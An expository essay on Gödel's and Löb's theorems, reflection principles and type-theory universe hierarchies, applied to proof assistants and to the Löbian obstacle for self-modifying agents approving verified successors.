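# Universe hierarchies in type theory and theory hierarchies for self-modifying agents: does strength run out?

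## Background: what it takes for one theory to prove another sound

A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules of inference. It is sound if all its theorems are true in the intended model, which for a theory of arithmetic is the standard natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Kurt Gödel's 1931 work implies that a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness. A stronger theory can often prove the first one sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness either, and doing that takes a still stronger theory. Theories therefore form hierarchies. In type theory, the family of formal languages behind many proof-checking programs, the levels are universes, which are types whose elements are themselves types, numbered so that none contains itself. In set theory, the levels are usually large cardinals, sets so big that the ordinary axioms do not prove they exist.

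Two groups meet this limit in practice. People who write proof-checking software want to prove it correct, and they have to do so in some theory. A smaller group has asked how an artificial agent that acts only on proofs could rewrite itself, or build a replacement, and prove beforehand that the replacement will behave as it should. Abram Demski, in his project description *seeking collaborators*, frames the general question as when one intelligence can trust another. The two interests have recently moved closer together. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that programs which modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification, and that progress in verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting.

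In both settings, a prover has to approve a successor whose proofs it has not yet seen. Each approval and handover is a generation. If every successor has to be weaker than its predecessor, a long enough series of generations may end with a theory too weak to be useful.

### Checking one proof and trusting all of them

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks definitions and proofs that a user writes in a formal language. Much of the program is there for convenience, such as proof search, notation and libraries. The kernel is the part that has to be right, because it accepts or rejects each finished proof by the rules of the theory. It is a fairly small piece of code.

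A kernel is possible because an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom of a formal system and whether a given step correctly applies a rule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). So an algorithm can also decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a proof. Gödel's coding turns this into arithmetic by assigning a number to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas. A formula Proof(p, x) then expresses that p codes a proof, in some fixed theory T, of the formula with code x. "There is a p such that Proof(p, x)" expresses that the formula with code x is provable in T.

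The notation T ⊢ A means that T proves A. □A is the arithmetical formula expressing that T proves A, with a subscript on the box when more than one theory is involved. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. T ⊢ A and □A are easy to confuse, but T ⊢ A is a fact about T, whereas □A is a formula that T or some other theory may or may not prove.

The kernel can check a particular proof of A in finitely many steps, without any assumption about T's proofs in general. Trusting every proof in T means accepting a claim about infinitely many proofs, and checking them one at a time does not establish that claim. Take Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for successor, addition and multiplication plus the principle of induction. For each number n, PA proves by calculation that n does not code a PA-proof of ⊥, but PA does not prove that no number codes such a proof. The Stanford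 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* uses this example to show that "for every x, it is provable that A(x)" does not imply "it is provable that for every x, A(x)".

### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

No single sentence of arithmetic can express that a theory of arithmetic is sound. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of that language, so there is no way to write "everything T proves is true" in one go. Logicians use schemas instead, with one sentence for each formula, and they distinguish several strengths:

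- **Consistency**, written Con(T), is the single sentence ¬□⊥.
- **Local reflection** is the collection of all sentences □A → A, for every sentence A.
- **Uniform reflection** is the collection of all sentences ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), for every formula φ with a free variable x. (Inside the box, x stands for the numeral that names the number x.)

A theory S trusts a theory T when S proves T's soundness schema, which is uniform reflection for T. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that every instance of local reflection is also an instance of uniform reflection. The local instance for ⊥ is consistency, since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. For a theory like PA, consistency is strictly weaker than local reflection, which is strictly weaker than uniform reflection.

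How much weaker consistency is depends on the kind of statement. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all numbers x, y, …, P", where a finite calculation settles P for any given numbers. "The equation x² + y² = 3 has no solution in whole numbers" is one. Con(T) is another, since it amounts to "for all p, p does not code a T-proof of ⊥". A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, which T can verify by calculating. So if T proved a false Π1 sentence, it would also prove the sentence's negation and be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves only true Π1 sentences. Even a very weak arithmetic such as S¹₂ can carry out this argument. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* reports that S¹₂ proves consistency equivalent to both local and uniform reflection restricted to a class of purely universal formulas.

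The guarantee does not extend to sentences outside that class. Let T be PA together with the axiom ¬Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, stated below, T is consistent if PA is. Yet T proves that some number codes a PA-proof of ⊥, which is false. A prover that relied on T would predict that a search for this number ends, but the search would run forever. "This program halts" and "this plan eventually reaches the goal" are also claims that something exists, so a successor's consistency is not enough to guarantee that its plans work.

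Reflection is also a substantive assumption, because adopting it makes new theorems about numbers provable, sometimes familiar ones. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) cites Leivant's result that, over primitive recursive arithmetic (a weak theory often taken as an uncontroversial starting point), restricted forms of reflection correspond to successively stronger forms of ordinary induction.

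### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T) if an algorithm can recognise T's axioms and T contains enough arithmetic. Primitive recursive arithmetic is enough for the standard proofs.

The wording of the provability formula matters here. J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of A only when no proof with a smaller code refutes A. If T is consistent, Rosser's formula and the ordinary one hold of exactly the same sentences, and yet T does prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's version. What rules out such substitutes is a set of three conditions that Martin Löb isolated in 1955 and that the ordinary formula satisfies:

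- **D1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A.

Löb used these to prove a sharper result than Gödel's: **if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.** The proof also uses the diagonal lemma, which gives, for any formula C(x), a sentence B that T proves equivalent to C applied to B's own code. The argument below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with the steps spelled out. Assume that T ⊢ □A → A.

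1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B with T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A).
2. Apply D1 to the left-to-right half of line 1: T ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)).
3. D2 moves the box inward: T ⊢ □B → □(□B → A).
4. D2 again: T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A).
5. D3 gives T ⊢ □B → □□B.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give T ⊢ □B → □A.
7. The assumption turns □A into A, so T ⊢ □B → A.
8. But □B → A is the right-hand side of line 1, so T ⊢ B.
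9. By D1, T ⊢ □B.
10. Lines 7 and 9 give T ⊢ A.

The assumption enters only at line 7. Everything before that holds for any A whatever, true or false.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥: if T proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(T), then T proves ⊥. A theory that proved every instance of □A → A would prove this one too, and so would be inconsistent. Uniform reflection contains local reflection, so no consistent theory that meets the conditions proves its own soundness schema in either form.

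By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A for exactly those sentences A that T already proves, and for those the implication is trivial. This limit applies to plain practical statements as well as to the odd, self-referential sentences familiar from Gödel's theorem.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T ⊢ □A → A. Then T plus ¬A proves ¬□A, the statement that T does not prove A, which is equivalent to the consistency of T plus ¬A. So T plus ¬A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves A.

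This limits what T can prove about itself, but it is no reason to doubt T. People can have excellent grounds for believing T sound that cannot be reproduced in T. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using induction along an ordering much longer than the natural numbers, a principle that PA does not prove. Anyone who accepts PA can also add its soundness schema as new axioms. The enlarged theory proves PA's soundness schema but not its own, and repeating this step produces one of the hierarchies mentioned at the start.

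### An agent that builds an agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They call a design "tiling" if it approves copies or close variants of itself, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

They imagine an agent A1 with a goal G. There is also a default outcome, which is what happens if nobody does anything of consequence. A1 performs an action only after proving that the action either reaches G or leaves the default outcome in place. One of the actions open to A1 is to build a second agent, A0, which works by the same rule. Let T1 be the theory in which A1 proves things and T0 the theory in which A0 does, and write □0 for provability in T0. For an action b, let Safe(b) be the statement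 "if A0 does b, the result is G or the default outcome". To justify building A0, A1 would reason like this:

1. If A0 exists, then for every action b, A0 does b only if □0 Safe(b).
2. If A0 exists, then for every action b, A0 does b only if Safe(b).
3. If A0 exists, the result is G or the default outcome.

Line 1 is a matter of reading A0's design. A1 can verify, for example, that the motors start only when a valid proof arrives. Line 3 is what A1's own rule demands before A1 may build anything, and it follows from line 2 plus a separate check that the default outcome holds if A0 never acts. The difficulty is the passage from line 1 to line 2, where A1 has to strip off the box. For that A1 needs

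∀b (□0 Safe(b) → Safe(b)),

which is an instance of the soundness schema for T0, with Safe in the place of φ.

Suppose that A0 uses the same theory as A1, so that T0 and T1 are both T. T cannot prove the whole schema, but it might still prove this one instance. For every formula φ, PA and any T of the kind considered here prove that □∀xφ(x) implies ∀x□φ(x): if a generalisation is provable, so is each case. If T also proves the instance that A1 needs, then T ⊢ □∀b Safe(b) → ∀b Safe(b), and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ ∀b Safe(b). So A1 can get from line 1 to line 2 only if it can already prove that everything A0 might do is safe. Requiring A0 to prove its actions safe is then unnecessary, because A1 could equally have built a machine that acts at random.

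The same difficulty arises in easier versions of the problem. If A0 has a fixed finite list of actions, A1 needs only one instance of local reflection for each action, but Löb's theorem applies to each instance separately. If Safe(b) is a Π1 sentence, for example because it says that some bad event never occurs, A1 could use Con(T0) instead of the soundness schema. But if T0 equals T1 and is consistent, T1 cannot prove Con(T0), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

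If A1 has A0's proof, or can work out which proof A0 will find, it can check that proof and derive Safe(b) directly, without mentioning soundness. To do this in every case, however, A1 would have to do all of A0's thinking in advance, and the usual reason to build a successor is that it will find proofs its builder cannot find, in situations its builder has not foreseen. Agent theorists therefore require A1 to talk about A0's actions only inside quantifiers, a rule stated on the Alignment Forum's page *Vingean reflection*. A1 may refer to "every action b that A0 takes", but may not predict that "A0 will take action 17". The page gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves but had good reason to believe, from the way it searched through possible games, that it was playing to win. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report by Fallenstein and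 Soares, describes the aim as reliable reasoning by an agent about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

Replacing the checker in a proof assistant is like the case of A1 and A0, except that a checker has no goal and no motors. The old checker, or the person relying on it, must approve the new one without reading every proof it will later accept. This requires the premise that whenever the new checker accepts an input as a proof of A, A holds.

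A1 can build an A0 that uses a weaker theory, T0, whose soundness schema T1 proves. A0 must then choose a still weaker theory for its own successor, so if the sequence of theories has a weakest member, the agent that uses it cannot build another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for constructions that avoid this, including an infinite descending sequence of theories and a single theory with an unspecified number of steps left to run. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong gave no positive result on that basis, but their paper sketches some for agents who maximise expected utility. The obstacle from Löb's theorem still applies to agents or checkers that require outright proof.

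### Three measures of strength

"Weaker" and "stronger" have several meanings for theories, and a successor can lose strength on one measure and keep it on another.

Consistency strength compares theories by what they prove about each other's consistency. If U proves Con(T), then U is stronger than T. Empirically, the natural theories that mathematicians use seem to line up neatly in this order. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, point out that this pattern fails for theories in general, because there are infinite descending chains of sound but artificial theories, each of which proves the next consistent.

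The proof-theoretic ordinal measures how far a theory can carry induction. A linear ordering is well-founded if it has no infinite descending sequence, and its length is then an ordinal. Pakhomov and Walsh define the ordinal of T as the supremum of the lengths of the primitive recursive linear orderings (those that a simple kind of program can compute) that T proves well-founded. For PA the value is ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the length of the natural numbers. Gentzen's consistency proof for PA used induction up to this ordinal.

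PA + Con(PA) has greater consistency strength than PA because it proves PA consistent, but both theories have the proof-theoretic ordinal ε₀. Con(PA) is a true arithmetical statement, and adding such statements as axioms never raises the ordinal.

Adding a soundness axiom to a theory can raise its ordinal, while adding only a consistency statement does not. A statement is Π¹₁ if it begins "for every set of natural numbers" and continues in the language of arithmetic. The statement that an ordering is well-founded is an example. Pakhomov and Walsh work with ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA and also has the ordinal ε₀. When they add the axiom that all Π¹₁ theorems of ACA₀ are true, the ordinal rises to ε₁, the next ordinal of the same type. According to *Analysis of a Double Kruskal Theorem* (2016), an analysis that assigns T the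 ordinal α generally also shows, in ACA₀, that "α is well-ordered" is equivalent to the soundness schema for T restricted to Π¹₁ formulas. An agent that gives its successor a theory with a smaller ordinal therefore gives up some induction, and with it some proofs that processes terminate.

For theories far above PA, people usually count universes or inaccessible cardinals. A cardinal is the size of a set. A cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

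- κ is uncountable, that is, larger than the set of natural numbers.
- If a set has fewer than κ elements, so does its power set, the set of all its subsets.
- The union of fewer than κ sets, each with fewer than κ elements, itself has fewer than κ elements.

So neither power sets nor small unions lead from below κ up to κ. The standard axioms of set theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel with choice (ZFC), do not prove that such a cardinal exists, if they are consistent, because an inaccessible cardinal yields a model of ZFC. The model comes from building sets in stages, starting with the empty set, taking the power set at each step, and collecting everything so far at limit stages. Let V_κ be the collection reached at stage κ. The power set of any member of V_κ is also in V_κ, because the member appears before stage κ and there are always more stages before κ. V_κ contains an infinite set because κ is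 uncountable. The axiom that needs the most care is replacement, which says that the image of a set under a definable function is also a set. Any member of V_κ has fewer than κ elements, by the power-set condition. The images of those elements therefore appear at fewer than κ different stages, all before κ, and by the condition on unions those stages have a bound below κ. The whole image therefore appears before stage κ. The remaining axioms are routine to check.

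ZFC plus "there is an inaccessible cardinal κ" can define truth in V_κ, because V_κ is a set, and can prove that every theorem of ZFC is true there. It therefore proves that ZFC is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove that such a κ exists if it is consistent. The number of inaccessible cardinals a theory assumes is a coarse measure of its strength, since ZFC + Con(ZFC) also proves ZFC consistent without assuming any.

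The model establishes trust for arithmetical formulas, but not for all formulas. V_κ contains the same natural numbers as the whole universe of sets, so an arithmetical sentence true in V_κ is true. ZFC with one inaccessible therefore proves the soundness schema of ZFC for arithmetical formulas. A formula about arbitrary sets can be true in V_κ but false in the universe, so some instances of the schema may not be provable. One example is "if ZFC proves that there is no inaccessible cardinal, then there is none". If ZFC with one inaccessible proved this instance, it would also prove that ZFC does not refute inaccessible cardinals. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

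## Hierarchies in which each level proves the level below sound

Set theory with one inaccessible cardinal proves ZFC sound for arithmetic, and set theory with two proves the same of set theory with one. In type theory, universes play the role of inaccessibles, and Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that the two hierarchies match almost level for level. Agent theorists use a third hierarchy, built by adding soundness schemas to a theory one at a time. In all three, a prover can approve a successor only if the successor uses a theory from a lower level.

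### Why there is no type of all types

In type theory every expression has a type, and a : A means that a has type A. For example, the number 3 has type Nat. Types are expressions too, so Nat needs a type of its own. A type of all types, called Type, would contain itself, which is written Type : Type. The first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, from 1971, had this rule, and Jean-Yves Girard showed within a year that it makes the theory inconsistent.

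In type theory, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. The theory is inconsistent if the false proposition has a term, because we can use that term to construct a term of any other type, and so prove every proposition.

Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves does not carry over directly, because "a : A" is not a proposition that can be negated inside the theory. Girard instead adapted Cesare Burali-Forti's older paradox about the ordering of all orderings. Here, an "ordering" is a type with a transitive, well-founded relation on it.

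1. Let Ω be the type of all orderings. If Type : Type, then Ω is a type like any other.
2. For orderings A and B, write A ≺ B if some order-preserving map sends all of A into the part of B below a single element b.
3. The relation ≺ is transitive. It is also well-founded, because an infinite descent A₀ ≻ A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ … would produce one inside A₀, by composing the maps that lead back to A₀. So Ω, ordered by ≺, is itself an ordering, and therefore an element of Ω.
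4. Every ordering A satisfies A ≺ Ω. To see this, send each a in A to the part of A below a. This map preserves order, and all its values lie below A in Ω.
5. Put Ω for A in line 4. Then Ω ≺ Ω, so Ω ≻ Ω ≻ Ω ≻ … is an infinite descent, which line 3 rules out.

Numbered universes, Type₁ : Type₂ : Type₃ and so on, block the argument at line 3. Ω can now collect only the orderings whose underlying types belong to a single Typeᵢ. Because its definition ranges over all of Typeᵢ, Ω is an ordering in Typeᵢ₊₁ and is not among the orderings it collects.

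The typing rules enforce this by keeping track of levels. If A is in Typeᵢ and B is in Typeⱼ, the type of functions from A to B is in the higher of the two universes. Lean and Rocq make one exception, for a universe of propositions called Prop at the bottom. A statement "for all x in A, P(x)" stays in Prop however high A is. Logicians call such a universe impredicative. New data types also have to respect the levels, so everything used to build an element of a data type in Typeᵢ must come from Typeᵢ or below. Werner points out in *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* that paradoxes return if this restriction is dropped.

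Cumulativity is the further rule that if A : Typeᵢ then A : Typeᵢ₊₁, so each universe includes the ones below it. Rocq has this rule but Lean does not, so Lean users explicitly wrap a type when they need a copy in a higher universe. Users seldom write the level numbers themselves. According to its reference manual, Rocq keeps a graph of constraints between universe variables. The variables can be assigned numbers only if the graph has no cycle, so Rocq rejects any expression that would create one, with the message "Universe inconsistency".

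### How much strength a universe adds

Werner translated two families of theories into each other. The first, CICᵢ, is the Calculus of Inductive Constructions (CIC), the type theory behind Rocq and, with some changes, Lean, with the universes Type₁ to Typeᵢ above Prop. The second, ZFCₙ, is ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals.

To get from types to sets, he interprets each universe as a set V_κ, where κ is inaccessible, and each function type as the set of all functions from one set to another. A true proposition becomes a set with one element and a false proposition becomes the empty set, so all proofs of the same proposition become the same object. He then shows, by going through the typing rules, that whenever t : T is derivable the value of t is an element of the value of T. The proposition "every proposition holds" has the empty set as its value. It therefore has no proof, and the type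 theory is consistent. The exact statement is:

**If ZFCᵢ₋₁ is consistent, then so is CICᵢ, even with excluded middle and two axioms of choice added.**

The number of inaccessibles is one less than the number of universes, probably because nothing in CICᵢ has the top universe as an element, so the class of all sets can interpret it and only the lower universes need a set each.

To translate sets into types, Werner adapted Peter Aczel's idea of representing a set as a tree. Given a type A and a function f that assigns a set to each a in A, sup A f stands for the set whose elements are the f(a). For example, the pair {x, y} is sup A f when A is the type of truth values and f sends one value to x and the other to y. Two trees count as equal if every element of each equals some element of the other. This definition isn't circular, because elements are always smaller trees. If A ranges over Typeᵢ,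 the type of all such sets belongs to Typeᵢ₊₁.

An extra universe yields an inaccessible because the whole construction can be repeated one level lower. The lower copy is a type of "small" sets, and since it is now a type available to the upper copy, sup collects all the small sets into one big set. The proof that this big set is closed under taking power sets is short. Werner's theorem in this direction is:

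**ZFCₙ can be encoded in CICₙ₊₂ with excluded middle and an axiom of choice.**

His introduction gives the number as n + 1, but the theorem and the diagram in his conclusion both have n + 2. In 1997 he had not finished the machine-checked proof that the big set yields an inaccessible cardinal, and said he was anticipating the result. Without the choice axiom, he could not derive the axiom of replacement in the encoding. *Sets in Coq, Coq in Sets*, a later formalisation of set-theoretic models of type theory, reports the same difficulty.

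Put together, the two theorems interleave the hierarchies. With "≤" for "is consistent if the next one is", and with Werner's extra axioms understood on the type-theory side,

CIC₁ ≤ ZFC₀ ≤ CIC₂ ≤ ZFC₁ ≤ CIC₃ ≤ ZFC₂ ≤ …

Mario Carneiro proved the corresponding result for Lean in his 2019 master's thesis on its type theory. He described the result in a chat exchange (Huỳnh and Carneiro, 2021), saying that Lean is equiconsistent with ZFC + {there are n inaccessible cardinals | n < ω}. Equiconsistent means that if either theory is free of contradiction, so is the other. The braces contain infinitely many axioms, one for each finite n. Lean here includes its three standard axioms, one of which is choice. Carneiro expects the consistency strength to be the same without them, but said in another exchange (Carneiro and Paz, 2024) that he had not yet proved it.

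Limiting Lean to finitely many universe levels gives a count like Werner's. In Rute's thread *Theory of Lean with n universes* (2024), Carneiro explained that a proof using n universes holds in ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, "up to a bit of fencepost error". He suggested imagining a kernel that reports an error for any universe above number 18. Anything this kernel accepts is provable in ZFC with 18 inaccessibles. This version of Lean could state that ZFC with 20 inaccessibles is consistent, since that is a statement about natural numbers, but could not prove it. The universe level of a statement is therefore a poor guide to the level its proof needs.

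François Dorais worried in the same thread that the kernel might pass through higher universes during checking without leaving any trace in the finished proof. Carneiro answered this by counting every universe in the full typing derivation, which can give oddly high numbers. Kevin Buzzard recalled an earlier count in which some statement about the empty set needed five universes, and Carneiro called the search for a better count an open research question. Still, people in the thread put Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, at only four or five levels. If those figures are right, a successor with ten universes could still check all of it.

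Equiconsistency is a weak guarantee for anyone who wants to rely on the theorems. ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are equiconsistent, yet the latter proves a falsehood if ZFC is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Bresolin and Mamino proved the stronger result that Lean and ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Someone who accepts those cardinals and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture can therefore conclude that the conjecture is true. Bresolin and Mamino checked the direction from set theory to Lean in Lean, and proved the other on paper.

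They describe the set theory as ZFC plus "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals". This has to mean the infinite list of axioms in Carneiro's statement, because their proof picks a finite n large enough for the particular theorem. A single axiom asserting infinitely many inaccessibles would be too strong. With it, the theory would prove that, for every n, one of the inaccessibles gives a model of ZFC with n inaccessibles. The theory would then prove that Carneiro's list is consistent, and therefore that Lean is. Since "Lean is consistent" is an arithmetical sentence, Lean would prove it too, by the equivalence, and by Gödel's theorem Lean would be inconsistent.

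Both results concern Lean's type theory as Carneiro described it in 2019. Lean 4 has since added features to its kernel. Carneiro (2024) warns in *Lean4Lean* that two of them, nested inductive types and a new rule for equality of structures, change the theory enough that his soundness proof no longer applies directly.

A prover that uses CICₙ₊₃ with Werner's axioms can encode ZFCₙ₊₁, which proves ZFCₙ consistent and hence CICₙ₊₁ consistent. Bresolin and Mamino's proof shows that the encoded numbers behave like the type theory's own, so the consistency result carries over to the type theory. A prover with seven universes can thus approve one with five. The approval covers the truth of arithmetical theorems as well as consistency, because the model that ZFCₙ₊₁ uses has the standard natural numbers. A finer argument may show that a prover can approve one with only one universe fewer. It cannot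 approve one with at least as many universes as it has, because it would then prove its own consistency.

### Adding soundness schemas one at a time

The hierarchy for agents starts with a base theory T, such as PA. T+1 is T plus the soundness schema for T, T+2 is T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. T+ω has the axioms of every T+n with n finite. Each finite stage after T therefore proves the soundness schema for the stage before it, and T+ω proves the schema for every finite stage, because these schemas are included as axioms.

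Such progressions come from Alan Turing, who studied them in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) as a possible way round incompleteness. In 1962 Solomon Feferman worked out what happens with soundness schemas in place of consistency statements. The progression can continue past ω. T+(ω+1) adds the soundness schema for T+ω, and each limit stage combines all the earlier stages. At infinite stages the theory needs a program that lists the earlier stages, and the choice of program greatly affects what becomes provable. Turing found that for every true Π1 sentence, a suitably contrived program makes the sentence provable by stage ω+1. The truth of the sentence is built into how that program behaves, so the method doesn't help an agent that does not already know the sentence is true. The programs used below are the obvious ones.

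Adding a universe strengthens a theory much more than adding a soundness schema. Let κ be inaccessible. Then V_κ is a model of ZFC with the standard natural numbers, so whatever ZFC proves about a number holds in V_κ. Every instance of ZFC's soundness schema is therefore true in V_κ, which makes V_κ a model of ZFC+1. By the same reasoning, it is also a model of ZFC+2, ZFC+3 and ZFC+ω. ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal therefore proves all these theories consistent. In Rute's thread, Carneiro similarly called repeated consistency statements a very weak way of gaining strength.

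### What an agent loses between PA+1 and PA

Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein described in 1944, give a concrete example of the loss. To build one, we write a number in base 2, then its exponents in base 2, then their exponents, until no number larger than 2 appears. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. We then write that term in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue.

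Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3 this is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the following term is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, and after that come 60 and 83. The terms keep growing for an extremely long time, but the sequence eventually falls to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. We can prove this by replacing the base in each term with ω. For instance, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't affect these ordinals, because ω has already replaced it, but subtracting 1 always lowers them. A sequence that never reached 0 would therefore give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist.

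The ordinals in this proof all lie below ε₀, but no smaller ordinal bounds them across all starting numbers. PA proves induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem. PA+1 does prove it. Let φ(n) be the statement that the sequence starting from n reaches 0.

1. Given any n, one can compute a tower of ωs that exceeds the first ordinal of its sequence. There is a standard recipe for a PA-proof of induction up to that tower, and from this a PA-proof of φ(n) follows.
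2. The recipe is simple enough for PA to verify that it always works. So PA proves ∀n □φ(n): for every n, PA proves φ(n).
3. PA+1 has the axiom ∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n)).
4. Therefore PA+1 proves ∀n φ(n), which is Goodstein's theorem.

PA can carry out everything except line 3. Suppose an agent may switch on a machine only after proving that the machine will stop on every input, and this machine runs the Goodstein sequence from whatever number someone types in. An agent using PA+1 can approve the machine, but if it builds a successor that uses PA, the successor cannot. The successor can still prove that the machine will stop for any particular number it is told in advance.

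PA+n likewise proves induction up to each ordinal below εₙ, where ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the next ordinals of the same type after ε₀. Each handover from PA+(n+1) to PA+n therefore loses some proofs that processes terminate.

### Why every chain of approvals is finite

Suppose an agent works in T+ω and wants a successor whose theory it trusts. Löb's theorem rules out T+ω itself, but any finite stage T+n will do, so the agent must choose n before any successor exists. If it chooses 3, the first successor uses T+3 and trusts T+2, the second uses T+2 and trusts T+1, and the third uses T+1 and trusts T. The fourth works in T and can trust no theory in the hierarchy, so the first successor is followed by only three more. Choosing a million instead of 3 would allow a million further successors.

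Starting higher postpones this choice. An agent at T+(ω+1) can build a successor at T+ω and leave the number to it. One at T+(ω·2), where ω·2 is the limit of ω+1, ω+2 and so on, first picks a k and moves to T+(ω+k). Its descendants then have k handovers before one of them reaches T+ω and must pick a finite number. A larger ordinal allows more such postponements, but the chain still ends:

1. If T+α trusts T+β, then β < α. Otherwise T+β would contain every axiom of T+α, and in proving T+β sound T+α would also prove itself sound, which Löb's theorem forbids if T+α is consistent.
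2. So a chain in which each agent trusts the theory of the next gives a descending sequence of ordinals α₀ > α₁ > α₂ > …
3. Suppose the sequence were infinite. Every non-empty collection of ordinals has a least member, so some αₖ would be the least. But αₖ₊₁ is smaller. The sequence is therefore finite.

For provers with universes, whole numbers are enough to label the levels. By the argument from Werner's theorems, a prover with 7 universes can approve one with 5, which can approve one with 3, which can approve one with 1. If a finer argument lowers the number of universes by only one at each handover, the chain from 7 has six handovers. That is the maximum for seven universes while each prover must prove the next one consistent. Full Lean, with a universe for every finite level, is like T+ω. It can approve a version with any finite number of universes, but the user has to choose the number.

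This leaves open whether an agent could escape by using theories from outside the hierarchy. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander proved a version of the result that does not mention T+α. He treats each idealised agent as the set of statements it knows. These statements are all true, the set is closed under logical inference, and a computer program can list it. Agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows that everything B knows is true and, for each kind of statement, A knows a program that lists the statements of that kind that B knows.

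Alexander measures an agent by the ordinals it can recognise. In his system, a program is a notation for an ordinal if everything it prints is also a notation for an ordinal. The program's ordinal is the smallest one greater than all the ordinals whose notations it prints. A program that prints nothing is a notation for 0, a program that prints only that one is a notation for 1, and a program that prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a notation for ω. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a notation for.

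Now suppose that A totally endorses B. A knows a program p that lists all the notations B knows. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything p prints really is a notation. A therefore knows that p is a notation too, and p stands for an ordinal above every one that B recognises. So A's level is strictly higher than B's. No infinite chain of agents can exist in which each totally endorses the next, and no agent can totally endorse itself. (William Reinhardt had proved the last part in 1985.)

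Alexander uses this to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer normally knows the code of the machine it designs and wants that machine to believe no mathematical falsehoods. If the designer knows that the machine believes none, the machine has a lower level than the designer. Alexander does not claim that this rules out an explosion, and he describes an exception in which two designers could each write half of a machine and keep their halves secret from each other.

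The theorem is more convincing as a limit on trust than as a limit on intelligence. A machine that works in a slightly smaller theory than its designer counts as less intelligent on this measure, even if it finds proofs a thousand times faster and would be better at nearly any task. The premise is also strong, because total endorsement covers B's claims about which programs stand for ordinals, and no formula of arithmetic can express these. The theorem does not apply to an agent that vouches only for its successor's arithmetical claims.

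### Infinitely many universes

Lean has a universe for every finite level, but this is not enough for it to prove a copy of itself sound. Each proof is finite, so it names only finitely many levels. A proof may also contain level variables, but setting each of them to 0, as Bresolin and Mamino do, leaves only particular levels. Every arithmetical theorem of Lean's type theory, L, is therefore a theorem of Lₙ, the version with n universes, for some n.

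For each n, L proves Con(Lₙ), because L has the further universes needed to build a model of Lₙ. But if L is consistent, it does not prove the single sentence ∀n Con(Lₙ). L proves that any proof of a contradiction in L is already a proof in some Lₙ, so if L also proved ∀n Con(Lₙ), it would prove Con(L), contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Likewise, T+ω proves the soundness schema for T+n for each n separately, but it cannot prove the schema for all n together, because it would then have proved its own soundness schema. This is why the agent at T+ω had to choose a particular n, such as 3 or a million, and could not let its successor use whatever finite stage turned out to be needed.

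L also comes close to proving the general statement ∀n Con(Lₙ), in the way that PA comes close to proving Goodstein's theorem. The proofs of Con(L₁), Con(L₂) and the rest all follow one recipe, and L can prove that the recipe works for every n. So L proves that for every n, L proves Con(Lₙ). To derive ∀n Con(Lₙ) from this, L would also need the principle that, for every n, Con(Lₙ) is true if L proves it.

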